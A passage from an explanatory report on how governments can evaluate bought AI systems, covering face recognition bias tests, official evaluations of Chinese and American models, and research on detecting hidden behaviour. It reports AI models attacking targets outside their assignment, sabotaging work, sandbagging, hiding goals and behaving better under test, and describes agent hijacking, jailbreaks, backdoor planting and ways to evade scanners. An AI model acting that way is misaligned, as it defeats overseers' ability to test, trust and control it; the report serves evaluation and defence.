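A police force in any country can look up its supplier in NIST's results, but it still has to check that the product on offer contains the version the supplier sent to NIST.

After the Bridges ruling, two British forces wanted a test closer to their own use of NEC's software. In the study the National Physical Laboratory published in 2023, about 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among ordinary passers-by. The software scores each comparison from 0 to 1 and alerts an officer if the score passes a threshold the police choose. At a threshold of 0.6, it recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 10,000 faces on the list, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000.

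At that threshold the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups or between men and women, though false alerts were so rare that a study of this size could detect only large differences. At lower thresholds, false alerts fell more heavily on black people. The same model can therefore treat people equally or unequally depending on the threshold the police choose, which an inspector with only NEC's weights could not have known.

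A later British result was much worse. In December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's test of an algorithm that police used to search the photographs in the Police National Database, made by the German company Cognitec. At one setting, a search for a white person who was not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time. The rate was 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Among black women it was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for black men.

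The Guardian reported that police leaders had raised the threshold in 2024 because of the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since bought a replacement, which the laboratory found could run without statistically significant bias. Outside testing had found a serious fault in a foreign product, but for more than a year the police decided how to respond, and the public did not know about it.

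### Chinese language models

A government can test an open-weight model without asking its maker. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published most of the official work on Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks with known answers. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

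The security results matter more to a police force or an army. CAISI tested whether agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, could be hijacked. In a hijacking attack, someone plants malicious instructions where the agent will come across them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. An AI agent that reads suspects' emails for the police could easily encounter such an attack.

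CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of his department, which is a reason to check whether the comparison was fair. Anyone can repeat much of it, because DeepSeek's weights and many of the benchmarks are public. For its next large test, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, CAISI (2026) committed to a list of benchmarks before seeing any results. It ran the model on rented machines with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup.

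| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Seen by few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Secret | 44% | 60% | 78% |

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's full set of benchmarks, it matched one released eight months earlier. The training data may have included the public questions or very similar ones, or the public benchmarks may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but in either case a buyer who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have overrated the model.

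To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats models as pupils and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale CAISI uses to report ability, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task where GPT-5.5 had an even chance, DeepSeek V4 would succeed roughly one time in 15. Because the method assumes a single general ability, it can rank models but won't show that one is good at mathematics and poor at reading Ukrainian handwriting.

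Results also depend on which abilities the testers include. For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only four to seven months behind the best proprietary models.

Test results can depend on the language of the questions as well as their subject. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking about topics on which the Chinese Communist Party has a set position. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7% when they were in English, and hardly any when they were in Spanish or Arabic. An intelligence service that tested the model only in English and then used it to summarise Chinese documents would have missed most of the slant.

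Testers also have to work fast. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July. The model appeared to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI noted that anyone running such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, just over five weeks after the assessment. Japan's AI safety institute then tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

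Even an open-weight model can be hard to test before its weights come out. The British and American institutes examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, when it was available only as a hosted service. This limited them to a few hacking tests, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-run ministry and even less useful to a ministry that wants the model for translation.

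### American language models

A government needs the developer's help to test a proprietary model in depth. Britain's AISI has had more of this help than any other foreign body. In 2025, AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it and CAISI access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, this included "helpful-only" variants, which are versions of a model without the usual training to refuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the system that monitors the model for misuse.

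If the public version of a model won't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it may be unable to, or it may be refusing. Testers can find out which by using a helpful-only variant, a version without the refusals. They can then work out how strong the refusals need to be.

With this access, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, combined with hijacking, let an attacker impersonate a user about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. A buyer testing a finished product could have found some of the same weaknesses but would have had much less influence over the repairs.

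AISI's published work on American models mostly examines whether they are dangerous. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment during a hacking exercise. The testers used other models to simulate the whole exercise, so no real system was at risk, and turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. GPT-6 Astra attacked without permission more often than two earlier OpenAI models. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on tests in a simulated company network with no deliberate way in, again with the safeguards off.

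These results help a government decide how worried to be about hackers. A police force would learn little from them about whether GPT-6 Astra summarises witness statements correctly, because the version it buys has the filters on and is used for different work. The finding about unpermitted attacks is more useful, since a force might connect the model to its own systems. Even so, the force would have to test the product as delivered on its own documents.

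### What the testers depend on

AISI's access has changed quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that received it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days later. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI early access, a first for the company, according to ITPro.

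Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), which cites Politico. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. By 11 October the government had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

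AISI could still test the models once they were on sale. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that it lost the period before launch, when a company can still change its safeguards. This loss matters less to a buyer than to a safety institute, because a ministry can wait a few weeks and test the version it will actually use, which may differ from the one the supplier gave testers earlier. A buyer of open weights can test them without the supplier's cooperation, and the European Commission has the legal power to require access to general-purpose models.

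Testers also need questions that suppliers have not seen and so cannot train on. NIST launched a testing service in July 2026 that supplies exclusive data for this reason (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). For military and intelligence work, good questions will often be classified too. A realistic test of a model that sorts intercepted messages requires intercepted messages, so the testers need security clearance and the model has to run on machines approved for such material. Britain's Huawei centre took about six months to vet each recruit.

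Laboratories also need money and some distance from politics. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head, that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The last claim needs qualifying, because NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3 and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. All the recent evaluations in that list concern Chinese models, so another government will find little there if it wants an independent American judgement of an American model.

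### Britain's AI Model Arena

The UK Ministry of Defence has run its own testing service, the AI Model Arena, since March 2026. An arena puts competing models through the same tests, so a buyer can compare them on defence tasks without relying on suppliers' figures. This could fill part of the gap left by AISI, which mostly measures danger. It would also suit the plan to swap models in and out of military systems.

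An arena score is less trustworthy if the supplier may enter many versions of a model and keep the best result. If a model gets 90% of a certain kind of question right, luck alone will typically move its score on a 1,000-question test by about one percentage point either way. A supplier that enters 20 slightly different versions can therefore expect a best score of nearly 92% without any real improvement. A ministry can prevent this by limiting the number of entries or by retesting the winner on fresh questions.

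The government has to record the exact model version and system instructions used in a test, then compare them with what the supplier delivers. If taking part is voluntary, suppliers with the weakest models are the most likely to stay away, so it is worth asking why a score is missing.

Publishing the full results would let Parliament and other forces judge the ministry's choices, but it would also reveal to an enemy the conditions in which the chosen detector fails. The ministry could avoid most of that harm by publishing the method, the number of tests and the overall error rates, while keeping failures on particular targets secret.

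### Proposals for deeper access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, set up a taskforce on how outsiders could examine leading models without creating new security risks. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes that developers, evaluators and officials use the same names, black-box, grey-box and white-box, for three levels of access. Grey-box access lies between the other two. The helpful-only variants that AISI received are a reasonable example, since the testers got more than a customer would but not the weights. The taskforce also drew up a matrix of access levels and security risks, so that precautions can match the level of access.

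RUSI's main recommendation is that security concerns should not block evaluations that matter for safety. To make this acceptable to suppliers, it suggests three principles: testers get only the access their task requires, take away as little data as possible, and lose access on a fixed date. For instance, a tester measuring how often hijacking attempts succeed against a model might get 30 days of access to a version with its filters off, but no copy of the weights.

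These principles, like tests run inside a sealed machine, suit planned measurements better than a search for a backdoor. The fixed end date is also a problem for a buyer, which will want to examine the model again after each update.

CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for running approved tests on models or data that the tester can't copy. Such software could ease a supplier's fear of theft and could also protect a ministry's secret questions from the supplier. It won't help if the supplier doesn't want an outsider to find anything. The supplier's government could also still intervene, since if Washington can ask companies to delay ordinary tests by an allied institute, it can ask them to delay deeper ones.

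### Whether testing from outside is enough

Outside testing is probably enough for most uses, provided that the buyer tests on its own material and repeats the tests after updates. Much government work with AI consists of frequent small tasks whose mistakes somebody will notice, such as transcribing interviews or translating routine letters. For these, an error rate measured on a few thousand of the buyer's own documents is more useful than model weights that nobody on the staff can interpret. The face recognition tests support this view, since they uncovered a bias of over a hundred to one without the supplier's help and pointed to the settings that caused it.

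A force that can afford only two specialists will usually learn more if they collect good test cases than if they study the model's weights. Any force can collect test cases, whatever its supplier allows.

The case against relying on outside tests is that they can miss rare failures and hostile ones. In November 2026, a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees wanted to steer American companies away from these models, and their wording reflects that. But Kimi K2 Thinking gives the general worry some support. Its answers changed sharply with the language of the question, and CAISI found this because it thought to ask in several languages. No tester can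 think of every such variation, and a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

How much this matters depends on who gains from a failure. Nobody has much reason to plant a backdoor in a tool that transcribes interviews about petty thefts. A supplier's government, or a spy among the supplier's staff, might well want one in a system that picks targets or decides which intercepted messages an analyst reads. A single failure at the right moment in such a system could help an enemy more than thousands of ordinary errors, and 10,000 clean tests would give the buyer almost no protection against it.

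A buyer can reduce the risk from a backdoor without finding it. It can run two models from unconnected suppliers on the same images and send every disagreement to an analyst, since a trigger planted in one is unlikely to work on the other. This fails if both suppliers trained their models on the same tampered data, and it is slower and more expensive than using one model. The analyst must also be able to spot what both models missed, which is hardest in the conditions where an army most wants a machine's help.

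## Experiments and proofs on finding hidden behaviour

A government that has a model's weights can search for hidden behaviour rather than rely on tests to trigger it. Researchers measure how well such searches work by building models with a hidden behaviour and giving them to inspectors who do not know what it is.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. Researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, and trained it not to reveal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and samples of the training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs and read its outputs, did not find it.

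According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the successes relied heavily on the training data. The experiment alone does not show how much the weights contributed, because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data. Three successes are also weak evidence that the method is reliable, since a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three attempts about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

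If the training data did make the difference, the result is discouraging for governments, which hardly ever receive it.

### Automated inspectors

People who have learned a model's hidden behaviour cannot search for it again, so researchers now use AI agents to run the same search many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), one agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

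Overt misbehaviour is easier to catch. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audits that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that sabotaged the company's work and flagged neither of the two normal ones. Nobody had trained these models to hide the sabotage.

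*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, uses 56 models built from a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are harmless, such as constant flattery. Others would worry a foreign ministry, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely reveal their behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and an investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The test included 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool.

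With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58% by automatically writing many varied openings of texts for the model to continue, outside the usual question-and-answer format. Tools for examining the model's activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but made the agent slightly worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

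The white-box tools gave the investigating agent useful evidence, but the agent did not always use it. In one model, which cheated on programming tasks, a tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another model, which was hostile to AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of the same clues.

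These results complicate the case for demanding weights but do not refute it. A buyer who holds the weights can always use the text-continuation technique, whereas a supplier's online service may not allow it, so holding the weights can help even inspectors who don't examine the model's internals.

AuditBench cannot measure the false alarm rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour. Its results also depend heavily on how the researchers made the models. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51% on the easiest group of models to 22% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group most resembles a model with a real hidden objective.

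### A loyalty that outside tests missed

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied behaviour closer to what a security service might fear. They made models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights that secretly favoured one politician. In about 70% of conversations where a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

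Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models, with 30 attempts for each. Auditors who did not know which politician benefited never detected the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user set it off. When they knew the politician, their best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. Automated audits that started with both facts drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of runs. But an unmodified comparison model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of runs, so a positive result was weak evidence of loyalty.

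Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods in these audits, but they had another AI model read samples of the training data. It picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common.

### Models that behave differently when tested

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Leading models can already do this to some extent. One form is sandbagging, or performing below one's real ability. A foreign model that hid its hacking skills would look safer than it is to a government laboratory testing for dangerous abilities.

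AISI ran a contest to see whether inspectors could catch models that hide their ability (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two of which scored at least ten percentage points below their real ability on some test. The team gave the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the inspectors. The inspectors had the models, their test results and a weaker model they knew to be honest.

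| Phase | Time allowed | Methods | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 person-hours | Reading transcripts, trying different prompts, examining activations | 1 of 5 |
| Two | 80 person-hours | Also training the models further | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the inspectors missed one of the sandbagging models and flagged all three honest ones. Random guessing would have got two or three models right on average. Examining activations worked better than reading transcripts, but the models' odd habits caused false alarms with both methods.

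Further training was more useful. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbagging models performed at full strength. The honest models sometimes improved too, so the inspectors could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. This hardly matters to a laboratory that only wants to know how capable a model is, because it can train the model a little and then measure it. The laboratory needs either the weights or a supplier willing to run the training, and it needs correct answers from the same test, since training on other tests did not restore the hidden ability.

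Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may have been easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms because of its own goals. Both sandbagging models came from the same 70-billion-weight original, and only one team of inspectors took part.

Because a supplier wants its product to do well in tests, a buyer more often faces the reverse problem, a model that behaves better during a test than in use. Restoring the model's full ability does not expose this difference.

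### Backdoor scanners

A backdoor scanner is a program that examines a model for signs of a hidden trigger. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded several years of work on these scanners under the name TrojAI. NIST tested the competing teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, two approaches proved most useful. The first looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models, when inspectors have other clean and backdoored models for comparison. The second tries to reconstruct the trigger from the suspect model, which takes far more computing but handles larger models better.

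Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that works without comparison models or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Backdoored language models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. The scanner collects these fragments, measures how strongly each one disturbs the model, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the scanner's detection figures.

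Two newer projects date from November 2026. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers by calculating a statistic from the weights, without running the model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that classifies models as clean, suspicious or backdoored.

| Scanner | Size of models | What the tester needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
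| TrojAI detectors (Reese and colleagues) | Little or no work above 7 billion weights | Weights, and for some methods comparison models | Four teams had perfect scores on one set of language models |
| Microsoft | 270 million to 14 billion weights | Weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, flagged none of 13 clean ones |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Backdoored models of 3 to 8 billion weights | Weights, and in some cases a reference model | Found 3 of 3 backdoored models, marked all 5 clean ones suspicious |
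| Khilar | About 360 million weights | Weights | Named a word or fragment of the trigger in 14 of 14 models |

The perfect scores in TrojAI came from test models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. Weaker triggers had made little difference in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions about a text. A good score on one collection of models is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will do on another.

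Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. In a harder task, where the trigger made models write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. It may also miss other kinds of backdoor, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images. The method depends on the model's output revealing the backdoor, which does not always happen. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 unprompted texts drawn from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, only one had anything to do with the backdoor.

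The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. By the same reasoning that gives the 3/n bound, the true rate could still be about 20%. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose a ministry scans 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, with a scanner that catches 88% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It gets about nine true alarms and 50 false ones. These are manageable if the scanner names a likely trigger, because an inspector can type it in and see what happens, whereas a label of "suspicious" gives the inspector nothing to test.

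Some alarms will point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. The TrojAI teams found that clean models develop weaknesses by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy can exploit these shortcuts just like planted triggers. An inspector who finds one in a tank detector may not be able to tell whether someone put it there, just as Huawei's inspectors could not tell a deliberate flaw from bad programming.

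Attackers can read about scanners and design backdoors to evade them. Khilar made eight models designed to defeat the scan. In each, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the weights, but it no longer ranked first in the overall ranking that the scan reports. Khilar describes this weakness but does not fix it.

### Checking the training data

Checking training data is harder for large models than the Anthropic and loyalty experiments suggest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of harmful documents needed to plant a backdoor barely changes as models grow. About 250 were enough for models of up to 13 billion weights.

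The largest of these models trained on 260 billion tokens. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million is harmful. An inspector who reads 100 at random has about one chance in 10,000 of seeing a harmful one. The planted share in the loyalty experiment was tens of thousands of times larger.

An inspector could use software to screen all the training data, but two findings from late 2026 limit what such screening can guarantee. In October, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misbehave. In November, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that harmful data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data of a similar kind.

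In one of their experiments with an eight-billion-weight model, the harmful data alone never produced the hidden behaviour. After the researchers added clean data, the trigger produced it 72% of the time. An inspector who tests each batch of data separately could therefore pass every batch and still end up with a backdoored model. Records of where each batch came from, which JSP 936 requires of British defence suppliers, still help trace who could have tampered, but the inspector also has to examine the finished model.

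### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, scanners can never improve enough to catch every backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In one published example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company could keep a secret key for altering any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell these alterations to applicants.

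The proof compares a backdoored model with an honestly trained one. An inspector examines a model and reports either "backdoor" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient inspector,

| P(reports "backdoor" when there is one) − P(reports "backdoor" when there is none) | ≤ ε

where ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ or any other such fraction as the size n of the problem grows. An inspector who tosses a coin scores exactly zero, so no efficient inspector can do noticeably better than that. "Efficient" means that the inspector's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Somebody with unlimited time could still find the backdoor.

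The paper proves one result for inspectors without the weights and another for inspectors who have them:

| | Inspector without the weights | Inspector with the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any model that sorts inputs into classes, however its maker trained it | Two types of small network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as digital signatures require | Certain problems about grids of points, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard to solve |
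| What the inspector cannot do | Find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original | Tell a backdoored network from a clean one |
| Who can use the backdoor | Only the holder of the key, even after others have seen it used | Anyone who has seen it used once |

The assumptions are reasonable. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on hard-to-reverse functions, and the newer American standards for quantum-resistant cryptography rely mainly on the difficulty of problems about grids of points. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but decades of attempts to solve them efficiently have failed.

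The result for inspectors without the weights matters most to governments that buy proprietary models, and it is close to final. A sufficiently skilled supplier could plant a backdoor that these inspectors' tests will not find, however good the tests become. An inspector who gets the weights of such a model still could not work out an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice the extra machinery that responds to it, because this construction is not designed to hide that machinery.

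### Whether the proof applies to large language models

The result for inspectors with the weights is much narrower. It covers networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. Training a large language model adjusts the weights in all of its dozens of layers, which might erase this type of backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. No one has proved that large language models are safe from undetectable backdoors, and the paper gives some reason to suspect that such backdoors are possible beyond the networks it covers.

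Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built a backdoor directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They claim that an inspector with the weights cannot bring out the hidden behaviour. This is weaker than undetectability, because the inspector may still see that part of the network looks strange.

Whether an inspector can find a backdoor also depends on who planted it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from these examples. An inspector with the weights and equally many examples could learn the same rule, so the attacker could not plant a rule that was too hard for the inspector to learn.

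Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. With 10,000 trigger examples and a learnable rule, the models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the inspector's reconstruction was 85% to 93% accurate. With a cryptographically hard rule, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

This result is encouraging, but it requires the inspector to already have many examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, and a ministry usually has none until after an attack. Kaneko found that an existing tool could supply usable examples for simple triggers but often failed when the trigger combined nine or ten phrases. The original result also does not cover attackers who can change the weights directly, as a supplier always can. It therefore offers some reassurance about outsiders who slip documents into a company's training data,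 but none about the company itself or a government that can give it orders.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison, credited to Or Zamir, to explain how a buyer might remove a backdoor without detecting it. A calculator shows the principle. Suppose a program adds whole numbers but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, and the buyer does not know which ones. To add x and y, the buyer picks a random number u and uses the fact that

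x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

The buyer has the program calculate x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two results. The numbers wrap round at some limit, like hours on a clock, so that x and y can't be worked out from x + u or y − u alone. Each question looks random, so a fault planted at exactly x + y is no more likely to be hit than a fault anywhere else. All three steps come out right about 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. If the buyer repeats the calculation with 101 different values of u and takes the most common answer, that answer will be right about 99% of the time.

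Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to some prediction tasks. The method does not need the model's weights, and it assumes nothing about the supplier's honesty that the buyer cannot check. However, it requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple pattern, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, as in the score with three weights in the first section. It does not work for tank recognition, because nobody knows how to split a photograph into random-looking photographs whose answers add up to the right one. A ministry whose problem is simple enough for this method could often train its own model, so the method is worth using only where it costs less than training one.

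Another approach is to add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers, so that a slight alteration to the input no longer matters. The 2022 paper shows that this works if the buyer knows how large the supplier's secret alterations are. A supplier who knows how much noise the buyer adds can defeat the method by using larger alterations.

The methods for large models are experimental. Anthropic showed in 2024 that a backdoor can persist through the usual safety training. Newer training methods have weakened backdoors in test models without knowledge of the trigger. But the TrojAI teams concluded that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Even after they reduced the threat in a model, they could not be certain that it was free of backdoors.

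### From the laboratory to a ministry

Researchers can calculate a success rate because they know where they put the flaw. A ministry that finds nothing in a foreign model will not learn whether it was right until something goes wrong, and may not even then. The laboratory success rates may also be too optimistic because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, a behaviour added through brief extra training may be easier to spot than one that developed during the original training.

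Inspectors in the laboratory experiments had cooperation that a ministry can rarely expect. Anthropic gave its three successful teams the training data, whereas the buyer of a sealed model does not even see the weights. Every scanner in the table above needs the weights, so such a buyer could use one only if the supplier agreed to run it. A supplier that had planted a backdoor would have good reason to refuse, or to run the scanner on a clean copy instead.

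Size is another difference. The largest models on which Microsoft tested its scanner have 14 billion weights, and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The detectors that find vehicles in drone pictures are much smaller, usually with well under a billion weights. TrojAI worked extensively on image models, and its weight analysis did best on small ones. If Polish inspectors had the weights of Saturn's object detectors, they could probably search them for backdoors more effectively than they could search a leading language model. They would first have to train clean and backdoored detectors for comparison, ideally with the same design and similar training images, because a method that worked on one kind of model often failed on another.

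A ministry has some advantages over the inspectors in these experiments. It may have more time, since AISI's inspectors had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model, while the Fraunhofer institute took up to eight months over one version of Gotham. A ministry can also make an informed guess about who would gain from a backdoor. A Polish inspector, for example, can start with the vehicles that a Russian attacker would most want a detector to miss. In the loyalty experiment, knowing who would gain raised the best detection rate from zero to 17%, which is low but came from only a few dozen questions.

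A ministry can also run its own version of these experiments. One team would plant harmless flaws in some copies of an open-weight model, and a second team would search all the copies without knowing which had been altered. This would measure how often the ministry's staff find a flaw and how often they raise a false alarm on the type of model they have to inspect. It would not cover flaws that the first team could not think of or did not know how to build.
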